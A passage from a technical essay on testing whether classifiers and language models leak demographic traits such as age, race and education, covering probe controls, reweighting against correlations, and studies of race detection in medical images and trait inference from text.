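When the target has two values and the most common value of the other trait has a share p, knowing the target label can raise the share of correct guesses about the other trait by at most V × √(p/2). With V at 0.035 and p at 0.425, that is about 1.6 percentage points. Someone who knew only a person's gender could therefore guess their race correctly at most 44% of the time, far below 62%.

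But the published V is probably too low. Song and Shmatikov report a V of 0.044 between gender and identity for the photographs of 500 named people. Each person has only one gender label, so identity determines gender and V should be 1. They also report 0.052 between 365 types of scene and whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, where V should again be 1. Using the larger number of categories in the formula instead of the smaller gives almost exactly these figures: 1/√499 is 0.045 and 1/√364 is 0.052.

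If they calculated the figure for race the same way, with four or five racial categories, the correct V is 0.06 or 0.07. That raises the ceiling to 46%, still well below 62%, so the conclusion about race holds. The conclusion about age in the medical records also holds, but more narrowly. With nine age bands, the reported V of 0.149 would become 0.42, and the ceiling would be about 28%. Song and Shmatikov's second network predicted age correctly 33% of the time, compared with 16% by guessing, so the yes-or-no illness label could account for most of the improvement but not all of it.

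A correlation between gender and race in the training data also doesn't explain the result for race. When the training faces were all of one race, which removed any such correlation, the result was still 61% to 62%, within the margin of error of the original figure.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that a network can learn to recognise races it has never seen. But they would get the same result if information about race simply passed from the pixels into the representation.

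For this test, they compared the result only with guessing the most common race. Trying to read race from an untrained network, from a network trained for an unrelated purpose, or from simple features of the pixels could have separated the two explanations. Their paper does include an untrained network, but only in a comparison of how much a network's internal numbers change during training.

The head start in fine-tuning is the closest thing to a control. It suggests that gender training produces features that are somewhat useful for predicting race, though a network trained on everyday objects might have the same head start. This is a real possibility in the scene experiment, because that network's first layers came from ImageNet. Some of its ability to distinguish 365 types of scene may predate its training on indoor and outdoor scenes.

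### What the same test finds in other networks

Researchers ran such controls on chest X-rays after finding that they could train networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on this task, which radiologists generally consider impossible.

An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), includes a frozen-feature test on a network trained to detect disease. A new output layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients, each compared with all the others. Race and disease are only weakly correlated in these data. Models given only the disease labels predicted race with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.61, so the correlation explains little of the result. The researchers had said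 beforehand that success in this test would suggest that the network had implicitly learned to recognise race.

Glocker and colleagues doubted that inference. They ran the test on a disease network trained on all patients and on one trained only on White patients. They added a network trained on ImageNet, which had never processed an X-ray, and one with random weights, which had no training at all. These are the AUCs for race on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays:

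| Network that supplied the frozen features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.01 either way, so the three trained networks perform about equally well. The ImageNet network can't have learned what distinguishes the X-rays of Black and White patients, yet its features work just as well. The network with random weights achieves between three-fifths and five-sixths of the disease network's improvement over guessing. For sex, the two disease networks and the ImageNet network all reached AUCs above 0.90. In that experiment, the restricted disease network was trained only on men.

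Race is also much harder to predict from the disease network's frozen features than from the X-rays. In *Reading Race*, networks trained directly to predict race on the same collection reached AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. If disease training had made the network specialise in race, predictions from its frozen features would probably come closer to those AUCs.

Glocker and colleagues explain the result with a network that sorts coloured shapes by colour. The network may need two features, and the same two may also identify the shape. Suppose colour depends on their sum and shape on their difference. A new output layer can then predict shape perfectly, although shape has no bearing on the colour decision. The new layer has its own weights, so its success doesn't show how the original layer used the features.

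If a network has learned a trait and relies on it, the frozen-feature test should come out positive, at least for the last internal layer. The output is normally computed from a weighted sum of the numbers in that layer, so if race affected the sum, a new linear layer could pick up the difference. But the test also comes out positive for networks that can't have learned anything about race, so a positive result isn't sufficient evidence on its own and needs a comparison.

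The X-ray controls don't prove that the disease network learned nothing about race. Two networks can reach the same AUC through different features, and disease training might have added some racial information while removing some that was already there. The controls also don't show what would happen with Song and Shmatikov's faces, where features from a gender network might predict race much better than features from an untrained one. Until someone runs that comparison, the 62% is good evidence that the representation reveals race, but only weak evidence that gender training is the cause.

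### Which controls to run

A frozen-feature test needs at least four controls, which should all use the same people, the same division into groups and the same kind of new layer as the main test.

- *An untrained network.* It has the same architecture as the model under test, but random weights. Its result is a measure of how much of the trait survives an arbitrary scrambling of the input. The tester should average over several sets of random weights, since one set may happen to do unusually well.
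- *An unrelated network.* Its developers trained it on other data for another purpose, so its result shows what general-purpose features can do.
- *An input-only baseline.* The tester predicts the trait from simple features of the raw input. For CVs these might be the length, the number of jobs and the earliest year mentioned.
- *Shuffled labels.* The tester assigns the ages in the training group to people at random, trains the new layer again and scores it against the true ages of the test group. The AUC should be close to 0.5.

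One unrelated network may not be enough for comparison. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports how well a new classifier could tell men's brain scans from women's using the frozen representations of five different models. On one collection of scans, balanced accuracy ranged from 68% to 91%. The scans were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models. If a tester picked a weak one for comparison, almost any other model would seem to have learned about sex.

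Input-only baselines can be surprisingly strong. Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race better than chance after shrinking X-rays to four by four pixels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests whether video models register that they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. Brightness, contrast and motion alone gave AUCs between 0.58 and 0.66, so the researchers used these values as the baseline instead of 0.5.

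Known facts about each person can also serve as a useful baseline. Gichoya and colleagues combined age, sex, disease and body size and still reached only about 0.65 for race, so these facts can't explain why networks trained on X-rays do so well. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race were weaker, didn't carry over well to other hospitals and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients.

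Shuffling the labels tests the procedure rather than the model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this control checks whether the link between labels and representations is real. The paper also compresses the representation into 64 random combinations of its numbers, but warns that this cannot replace a chance baseline because the compressed version keeps some of the original information.

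Ordinary shuffling can fail to reveal that the same people are in both the training and test groups. To check for this overlap, a tester can assign each person a random age group, use it for all of that person's records, and train and test the new layer on these invented labels. The layer can then score above 0.5 only by recognising individuals.

Suppose the degree classifier's frozen features predict age with an AUC of 0.82. An untrained network gives 0.70, a general-purpose language model 0.81, and CV length and number of jobs 0.78. The 0.82 is far above the 0.65 possible from the degree label alone, so the features contain information about age that the correlation between degree and age doesn't explain. But the degree training can't explain much of this, since the general-purpose model wasn't trained on this task and does almost as well. If that model had reached only 0.72, and CV length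 and number of jobs only 0.65, it would be much more plausible that the classifier had developed age-related features during degree training.

The table assumes that the intervals are narrow enough to tell the figures apart.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The output's AUC for age matches the correlation-only prediction, and is 0.5 among graduates and among non-graduates | The output reveals age only through degree status |
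| The output's AUC for age is above the prediction | The scores differ by age among people with the same degree status, unless the degree measure is too coarse or the records are wrong |
| The output matches the prediction, but the frozen features exceed what the true label allows | The representation reveals age to someone with access to it, but the output doesn't pass on the excess |
| The frozen features do no better than an untrained network | Age information in the input passes through; there is no evidence that the model learned it |
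| The frozen features beat an untrained network but not an unrelated one | General-purpose features are enough to read age |
| The frozen features beat every control | Training for degrees probably produced features that also track age |
| Simple features or known facts predict age as well as the frozen features do | The model may add nothing to what these already reveal |
| The fine-tuned network does well, but no better than one trained from scratch | The new data taught it to predict age |
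| A linear layer finds nothing, but a more flexible one does | The representation contains age information in a less accessible form, or the flexible layer is doing most of the work; the untrained network can help to decide |
| Shuffled labels give an AUC clearly above 0.5 | The procedure has a fault, such as the same people in both groups, and the other results are unreliable |

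## Breaking the correlation to test the explanation

If a degree classifier reveals age only because younger people more often hold degrees, the leakage should disappear in a sample where age and degrees are unrelated. A tester can build such a sample from the people already tested.

Breaking the correlation is a better check than looking at its size. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rules out correlation as the reason sensitive attributes could be inferred, because their coefficients with the target were below 0.3. But age and degrees have a correlation of about 0.30 in the invented population, which is enough to raise the AUC for age from 0.50 to 0.62. The paper also relies on coefficients below 0.1 between the sensitive attributes and the other features, but small coefficients can add up. Ten features unrelated to each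 other, each with a correlation of 0.1 with age, have a combined correlation of √(10 × 0.1²) = 0.32.

### Removing the correlation from the test data

*Reweighting* keeps everyone in the sample but counts some people more than others. Each person's weight is the number of people expected to share their combination of age and degree if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

| | Actual number | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
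|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 300 | 225 | 0.75 |
| Under 40, no degree | 200 | 275 | 1.375 |
| 40 or over, degree | 150 | 225 | 1.5 |
| 40 or over, no degree | 350 | 275 | 0.786 |

After weighting, each age group has 225 graduates and 275 non-graduates. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 labels 235 people in each group as graduates, so someone who guessed age group from its labels would be right half the time.

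To calculate a weighted AUC, the tester weights each pair of a younger and an older person by the product of their individual weights. Pairs in which only the younger person has a degree then count as much as pairs in which only the older one does. The two cancel out, and the correlation-only prediction falls from 0.62 to 0.50. If the measured AUC is still 0.60, something other than the correlation must be producing it, and chance is unlikely because the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 in a sample of this size.

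The classifier that favours mentions of student loans still predicts age to some extent after reweighting. Its output gave the right age group 65% of the time in the original sample and 57% in the reweighted one. Reweighting removes the correlation's contribution but not the difference in true positive rates between younger and older graduates.

Reweighting reduces precision somewhat. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 909, so the weighted sample gives about as much precision as 909 unweighted people.

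*Matching* pairs a younger person with an older person of the same degree status. The invented population yields 150 pairs of graduates and 200 pairs of non-graduates, leaving 300 people unused. Matching is most useful for holding several traits constant at once, such as degree, occupation and region, because the tester can use the closest available partner when no exact match exists.

*Dropping cases* at random until every cell matches the smallest in size leaves four cells of 150, or 600 people. It's the simplest method and works with any software, but it discards the most data. The result also depends on who gets dropped, so the tester should repeat the test with several random selections.

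The tester can also *test within one level of the target*, without adjusting the sample, as with the separate AUCs for graduates and non-graduates described earlier. This shows where an excess comes from. In the student-loan example, the yes-or-no output has an AUC for age of 0.65 among graduates and 0.50 among non-graduates. Separate AUCs can also reveal differences that a weighted AUC hides. If a classifier favours younger people among graduates and older people among non-graduates, the two effects may cancel out in the weighted AUC.

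### Removing it from the training data

Changing the test data does not change the model. The result shows whether the output reveals age beyond what degree status explains, but not how the model learned to reveal it. The correlation may still be responsible, because it was present in the training data.

Suppose younger people's CVs more often use a certain template, which is equally common among graduates and non-graduates of the same age. In the original training data, the template is still a useful clue to a degree because younger people more often have degrees. The classifier therefore learns to give these CVs higher scores, and it will still do so when tested on a reweighted sample. If the developer retrains it on reweighted data, the template no longer helps to predict degrees, and the leakage should disappear. Retraining won't remove the leakage from mentions of student loans, because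 they are good evidence of a degree whether or not age and degrees are correlated.

Testing both versions of the model on balanced data can distinguish these cases:

| AUC for age, original model | AUC for age, retrained model | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | The output revealed age only through degree status |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | The correlation in the training data taught the model to respond to signs of age |
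| 0.60 | 0.60 | Features that help to predict degrees also reveal age, or the balancing missed something |

A developer can match or drop training examples in the same way as test examples. To reweight them, the developer multiplies each person's contribution to the training error by that person's weight.

Training on only one group, such as people of one race, is more drastic because it removes every correlation with race, measured or not. Song and Shmatikov did this with faces. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (Khara, Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) did it with mammograms, training one network to grade breast density on only Black patients, another on only White patients and a third on both. New output layers on the frozen features then predicted race with AUCs of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.79, respectively. If the third network had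 learned about race from the differences between its patients, its features should have predicted race better than the others, but they did slightly worse.

The correlation between density and race in the test data doesn't explain these results either. Given the numbers of Black and White patients at each of the four density grades, predicting race from the true grade alone would give an AUC of about 0.57. As with the faces, information about race could have passed from the image into the features.

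This method works better for traits with a few fixed categories than for age, because a classifier trained only on people under 40 can still learn to tell a 22-year-old from a 38-year-old.

### Varying the correlation in steps

A single balanced version of the training data allows only a before-and-after comparison. The case for a causal link is stronger if leakage rises steadily with the correlation. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 models on data with different imbalances and correlations. In their main dataset, the models had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and the sensitive attribute was a blue or red background. In the balanced version, half of the even digits and half of the odd digits had a blue background. In one correlated version, 10% of even digits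 and 90% of odd digits had a blue background, and in another, 1% and 99% did.

The test data stayed balanced, so under the correlation-only explanation, the models should have labeled equal shares of blue and red images as even. Instead, accuracy and the measures of equal treatment fell sharply for all the models when background color was correlated with digit type in the training data, and fell further in the more extreme version. Since the test data didn't change, the difference must have come from training. Making blue backgrounds equally rare among even and odd digits lowered these scores less.

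The effect also depended on how prominent the attribute was. When Reddy and colleagues used the position of a small box in the image instead of the background colour, most models still became less fair, but by a smaller amount. A coloured background is about the easiest signal for a network to detect, so we can't infer much about CVs from the size of the effect in these images.

These experiments concern the output, but Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, also examined the representation. They trained networks to detect blond hair in photographs of faces, or fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In the most skewed training sets of 10,000 images, nearly all the blond people and patients with fluid were women, and the two rarer combinations of sex and label had only 25 images each. They then increased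 these numbers in steps. The table gives the AUCs for predicting sex from the frozen features, on balanced test data.

| Target and network | 25 exceptions per cell | 1,000 | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.972 |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Fluid around the lungs, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Fluid around the lungs, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.792 | 0.758 |

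Only the last row shows a clear fall. The test sets had 1,000 images, so the small changes in the other rows could be noise. The correlation in the training data therefore can't be the main reason these features reveal sex. A more likely reason is that the networks started from ImageNet weights, which were enough to predict sex from X-rays in Glocker and colleagues' tests.

Balancing did change the outputs, and accuracy in the network's worst cell rose as the exceptions became more common. A tester who looked only at the frozen features would have missed most of the correlation's effect.

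A correlation in the training data can also make information easier to extract from a network that would encode it anyway. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) studies networks that outline objects in pictures, such as birds in front of different backgrounds. When the training correlation between object and background was 0.95 instead of 0.5, a few components of the features for the object itself were enough to predict the background. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) simulated differences between groups in how common the target label was. All the models trained in the ordinary way encoded demographic information more strongly than accurate prediction required.

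### Do known proxies explain race detection in medical images?

Gichoya and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind after finding that networks could predict race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. They considered proxies such as body mass index, disease and breast density, which all vary somewhat between racial groups and affect how a scan looks. They first predicted race from each proxy without the images, then held some of the proxies constant and predicted race from the images.

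| Proxy | AUC for race from the proxy | AUC for race from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of similar body mass index |
| Disease labels | Up to 0.61 | 0.91 to 0.95 among patients with no disease finding |
| Breast density | 0.54, or 0.61 with age added | 0.81 across all mammograms |

The paper's abstract gives 0.61 for breast density, but that figure includes age. With or without age, the named proxies don't explain how well the network predicts race. A network that estimated body mass index perfectly and used nothing else would reach only 0.55. The results within a single level of a proxy are even stronger evidence, because race was as easy to predict among patients with no disease finding as among all patients.

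However, the AUC for Black patients was only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases. Balancing may have left too few images to train on, but it is also possible that disease contributes to the predictions.

A test like this can rule out only the proxies that someone thought to measure. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper by William Lotter as finding that technical recording parameters, such as the view position from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a lot to race detection. Gichoya and colleagues had shown that race detection still worked for networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine. That makes differences between hospitals an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out view position, which can vary within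 one hospital.

Sutariya and Petersen therefore left out side views and chose test images so that each of 11 diseases was about equally common in four racial groups. They could predict race from the frozen features of a disease network with an AUC of only 0.64. In *Reading Race*, the same kind of test on the same collection gave 0.80 to 0.86. It isn't clear how much of this large drop comes from removing the correlations, because Sutariya and Petersen also used only one image per patient, randomly altered the images during training and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group.

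Other researchers have looked for the signal in the images themselves. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) asked whether it lies in the shades of grey rather than in anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen report that counting the pixels of each shade was enough to identify race. This fits Lotter's explanation, because the shades depend partly on how a machine takes and processes the image, but they also depend on the body.

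In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict race, selected the X-rays it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence, and used an AI system to describe how the two sets differed. The differences were mostly in medical devices and procedures, such as the position of a breathing tube, rather than in anatomy. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction, but this is too strong because they didn't match patients on these factors to see whether the AUC fell. Selecting only the most confident cases may also have exaggerated the differences.

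The most direct challenge came from Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*. They took a network trained to tell White from non-White patients and changed only the test data. At one extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others women; at the other, the reverse. The AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to 0.87. A similar experiment with patients under and over 40 gave 0.93 and 0.85. These results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that race prediction "may primarily be mediated by the detection of other confounding features". If the network had been detecting sex alone, its AUC would have gone from nearly 1 to nearly 0, or the other way round. Sex and age seem to have had a small effect on a network that relied mostly on something else.

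The same argument is much more convincing for heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks trained on one hospital's videos predicted White race with an AUC of 0.59, which fell to 0.57 when the researchers matched the training data on sex. Predicting race from patients' recorded illnesses alone gave 0.62. The researchers then skewed the data in steps until all the White patients were men and all the others were women. Across these experiments and similar ones with age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and the top of that range matched the networks' AUC for predicting sex or age.

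The test videos must have been skewed in much the same way. In the hospital's ordinary data, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients are men. A network that ranked people by sex with an AUC of 0.84 would distinguish these two groups with an AUC of about 0.515. So the experiment shows that a correlation can produce a high AUC for race, but not that correlations of ordinary size do.

### How the test can mislead

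An unmeasured third trait is the hardest problem to rule out. Even in a balanced sample where measured race or age is unrelated to the target, it may still be related to something else that affects the score. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks that predicted race from heart MRI scans responded most to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts, and they stayed accurate when the heart was removed from the images. Balancing heart disease between the groups would hardly have affected that signal.

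Similarly, suppose the tester reweights the invented population by degree but doesn't treat people who went to college without finishing as a separate group. With the error rates used earlier for this group, the output still predicts the right age group 55% of the time. Reweighting by three levels of education would lower this to 50%. Wrong degree records cause the same problem, since balancing the recorded degrees doesn't fully balance the real ones.

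Reddy and colleagues show that a third trait is easy to miss. When they correlated the small box with the target but measured fairness only for background colour, they found no clear trend, even though the models had learned to use the box. Their example is glasses, which can correlate with age even if no one thought to record them.

Coarse age bands matter most when a developer balances the training data. Each half of the data may contain 45% graduates even though people in their early twenties, many of whom are still studying, hold far fewer degrees than people in their thirties. Signs of exact age then still help to predict degrees, and the retrained model may learn them. Coarse bands are also a problem when age is the proxy being removed. Bachina and colleagues split their patients only at 40, so White patients could still have been older on average within each age band.

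The choice of cut-off also changes the correlation. Reddy and colleagues used this with census records, where the target was an income above $50,000. They moved the age dividing people into two groups until one group made up 6% of high earners and 36% of the rest. A tester should fix the cut-off before seeing any results, or report several.

*Tiny cells* make a balanced result unreliable. Suppose only five of 500 older people had degrees, compared with 445 of 500 younger ones. Balancing the data would give each of those five graduates a weight of 45, and the effective sample size would drop from 1,000 to 85. A few unusual CVs could then determine the result. Achara and colleagues had this problem with brain scans. In their most skewed training set, one of the four cells held eight scans from just two people. As they made the data more balanced, the AUC for predicting sex moved up and down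 between 0.72 and 0.80. With 502 people in the test set, the margin of error is about ±0.04, so the figures don't establish a trend.

More data may not help if the proportions stay the same. Reddy and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 25 blue images and 24,975 red ones, then increased both numbers up to a thousandfold. The network made little use of the extra blue images, so the imbalance seemed to matter more than the scarcity. A model designed to reduce bias did improve with more data, so scarcity had been part of its problem.

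*Selection* can create a correlation that is absent from the wider population. For example, a population might have 500 younger and 500 older people, with 225 graduates in each group. A recruiter adds every graduate to a database, but adds non-graduates only if they have ten years' work experience, which 20% of the younger non-graduates and 80% of the older ones have. The database then holds 280 younger people, 80% of them graduates, and 445 older people, 51% of them graduates. A classifier that predicts whether someone has a degree with an AUC of 0.90 would predict age with an AUC of about 0.62 in the database, compared with 0.50 in the population.

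Reweighting the database would remove this correlation, but the result would still apply only to people like those in it. Younger non-graduates with ten years' experience are unusual, and their CVs may look more like those of older people, so the test could understate the leakage among job seekers in general. Hospital data have the same weakness, because they include only patients who had access to care and whose doctors saw a reason to order a scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* lists this as a limitation.

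## Testing language models that infer several traits from text

A degree classifier has one target trait, so a tester knows which correlation to start from. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It has no target trait, and anyone can give it a letter and ask for the author's age, education, gender or religion. The tester therefore has to pick a pair of traits and treat each in turn as the target.

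A model may also base its guess about one trait on its guess about another. Suppose a model can tell from people's writing whether they are under 40, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, but picks up no signs of education. Asked about education, it answers "degree" for everyone it classifies as under 40 and "no degree" for everyone else. It would be right about 590 of the 1,000 people in the invented population, compared with 550 for always answering "no degree", so it would seem to detect education even though it detects only age.

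To test whether a model infers education only from its estimate of age, the tester can compare people to whom the model gives the same age score. If it does, its education guesses will be no better than chance within each group. Comparing people of the same *true* age is less reliable, because the model may systematically overestimate the ages of graduates.

A language model takes the earlier parts of its answer into account as it writes the rest, so if it lists age before education, its guess about age can influence its guess about education. Asking about each trait in a separate conversation prevents this, though the network may still derive one trait from the other internally.

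### Dating profiles and GPT-3.5

In *Language Models Model Us* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model, on essays that users of the dating site OkCupid wrote in 2012. Each prompt covered one trait and gave the model about 300 words by one person and a fixed set of answers to choose from. Most experiments used 300 profiles.

| Trait | Always giving the most common answer | GPT-3.5 |
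|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

For sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 did far worse than it would have done by calling everyone straight.

GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on accuracy when predicting age, but its probabilities were slightly worse than using each age group's share as the prediction. After eggsyntax recalibrated them, they were much better than those shares. The model's scores did contain information about age, but they were overconfident, so a tester who relied on the raw probabilities would have concluded that the model could not infer age.

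GPT-3.5's education guesses are unlikely to have come from its age guesses. Even if age and education went together perfectly, age guesses that are right 66% of the time would give the right education only about as often, not 79% of the time. The reverse is also unlikely. For the education guesses to explain the age result through correlation alone, the share of college-educated people would have to differ by about 55 percentage points between the younger and older users, several times the gap among American adults. So GPT-3.5 probably responded to some signs of age and some signs of education, although a single feature of the writing could be a sign of both.

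Dating profiles are easy test material because people write them to describe themselves. When eggsyntax used student essays on set topics instead, accuracy for gender was about ten points lower.

### What newer models infer from conversations

Newer models don't always do better, because results depend heavily on the text. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people who reported their own traits. The model had to infer seven traits from each conversation in a single prompt, with its reasoning mode switched off. It did better than always giving the most common answer only for gender (59% compared with 50%) and English proficiency (70% compared with 59%). For age it scored 51%, compared with 53% for the most common answer. For education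 it scored 33%, no better than choosing at random.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for social media posts. Anthropic's Claude was right about an author's race 79% of the time, but 79% of the authors were white, so always guessing white would have been about as accurate.

Language models can infer more about people from longer chat histories. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed everything users had openly said about themselves and gave the rest of their chat histories to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They measured the results by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

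| Trait | Most common answer | Ordinary trained classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Age was the hardest of the three traits to infer. The model typically needed 70% of a person's history before its age guess settled on the right answer, compared with 5% for gender. It also barely beat the ordinary classifier on age, so inferring age from these logs doesn't seem to require a language model.

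One possible proxy is the topic of conversation. In PRISM, younger people are more likely to discuss looking for a job, so a model that detects only this topic can appear to detect age. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics predicted the advice models gave far better than users' traits did. Testers should therefore measure how well the topic alone predicts age before concluding that a model uses subtler cues.

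All these tests force the model to answer. *DAIQ* (2025) examines whether models decline to guess when a question contains no demographic information. That matters for leakage tests because a model that always answers will guess age and education even without evidence, and those guesses may just follow the usual correlation between the two.

### Applying an age probe to education

A tester with access to a model's internals can go further than asking it questions. The tool is a *probe*, the usual name in language-model research for the new output layer in a frozen-feature test. To find out whether a model's age signal is also an education signal, the tester trains a probe on one trait and scores it on the other:

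1. Collect texts written for the same purpose by people whose age and education are both on record.
2. Train the probe to predict age on a sample reweighted to make age and education unrelated.
3. Without changing the probe, measure its AUC for age and for education on new texts.
4. Compare the AUC for education with the correlation-only prediction for those texts.
5. Repeat the comparison using only authors who defy the usual pairing.
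6. Do the same with an education probe and age.

If the age probe has an AUC of 0.90 for "under 40" in the invented population, the correlation-only prediction for degrees is 0.62. An AUC of 0.75 for degrees would mean the probe also responds to education, or to something else correlated with it.

With ordinary texts, the AUCs predicted under the two explanations differ by perhaps a tenth. Step 5 makes the difference much easier to see by using atypical authors, who in this population are the 200 younger people without degrees and the 150 older people with them. Among these 350, a probe that responds only to age would usually rank a younger non-graduate above an older graduate, so its AUC for degrees would be 0.10, the reverse of its 0.90 for age. A probe that responded to education would have an AUC above 0.5.

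Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, applied probes across traits in this way, though for facts about known people rather than guesses about authors. They trained one probe to predict a person's birth year from a model's internal numbers and another to predict the year they started work. Then they applied each probe to the other trait, using 402 people with both years on record.

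Birth year and the start of work are strongly correlated, so some transfer was inevitable. To remove it, Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation, which is the correlation between the "leftovers" in the earlier formula for traits measured on a scale. In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe had a correlation above 0.3 with birth year after they controlled for the start of work, and below 0.2 with the start of work after they controlled for birth year. With the same controls, the probe trained on the start of work had a correlation below 0.2 with the start of work and above 0.4 with birth year. It predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did.

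So the "start of work" probe was largely a birth-year probe. The tester would have missed this by running the transfer in only one direction. However, the prompts asked the model for whichever year was being tested, so both probes may partly have picked up the model's representation of the requested year. Testers who study authors can avoid this by using the same text and the same prompt for both traits.

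One component of a model can carry several signals at once, so finding two traits in the same component does not prove that they share a signal. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) describes an attention head, one of 1,024 small components in a model, that tracked real differences in opinion between groups defined by age, education, income, religion and politics. The tester therefore needs to check the probe's direction within the component.

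### A correlation baseline from the study of personas

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest published example of comparing probe transfer with a correlation. The researchers had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, first as its ordinary assistant self and then as six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil man. They used the choices to calculate how strongly each persona favoured each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a probe to predict one persona's preferences from the model's internal numbers and applied it unchanged while the model played another.

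If the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, it could predict another persona's preferences only as far as the two agreed. Gilg and colleagues therefore used the correlation between the two personas' preferences as the baseline. The probes exceeded this baseline in all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona. The assistant's preferences had a correlation of -0.146 with the evil persona's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of +0.243.

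Some of the smaller gains could be due to noise. The preference scores are estimated from a limited number of choices, and errors in them weaken the correlation between two personas. A probe that smooths out those errors could beat the baseline without responding to the second persona. But smoothing can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, so the evil persona's result is much better evidence than the count of 42 out of 42.

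Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the text alone could explain the result. The probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for the assistant and reversed the order for the evil persona. A similar probe on a separate text-encoding model didn't reverse the order.

The transfer was partial. Across the 30 combinations without the assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the persona it was trained on and 0.43 with the persona under test. Transfer failed almost completely between the assistant and a sadistic persona that the researchers trained into the weights of a larger model, with correlations of -0.10 and 0.05. An age probe may similarly work on one kind of writing and fail on another, so its low score for education is informative only if it still predicts age in those texts.

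### How much the wording gives away

Even a probe with excellent accuracy may be reporting what is plain from the words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against two reference points. The *floor* is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the trait, so it is a version of the input-only baseline. The *ceiling* is how well anything could predict the trait from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's result becomes a share of it:

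share of headroom recovered = (probe - floor) / (ceiling - floor)

For example, scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, had an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Simple inputs alone reached 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, so the model recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

The headroom between floor and ceiling can disappear because simple inputs are enough to predict the answer, which raises the floor, or because even the full input reveals little, which lowers the ceiling. Garg demonstrates the second case with small networks that combine the results of several scientific studies. When the studies became noisier, the ceiling fell from an R² of 0.82 to 0.47, and a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe still recovered about 80% of the ceiling, so its lower score doesn't show that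 the representation got worse.

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known claims about language models and similar networks, with mixed results:

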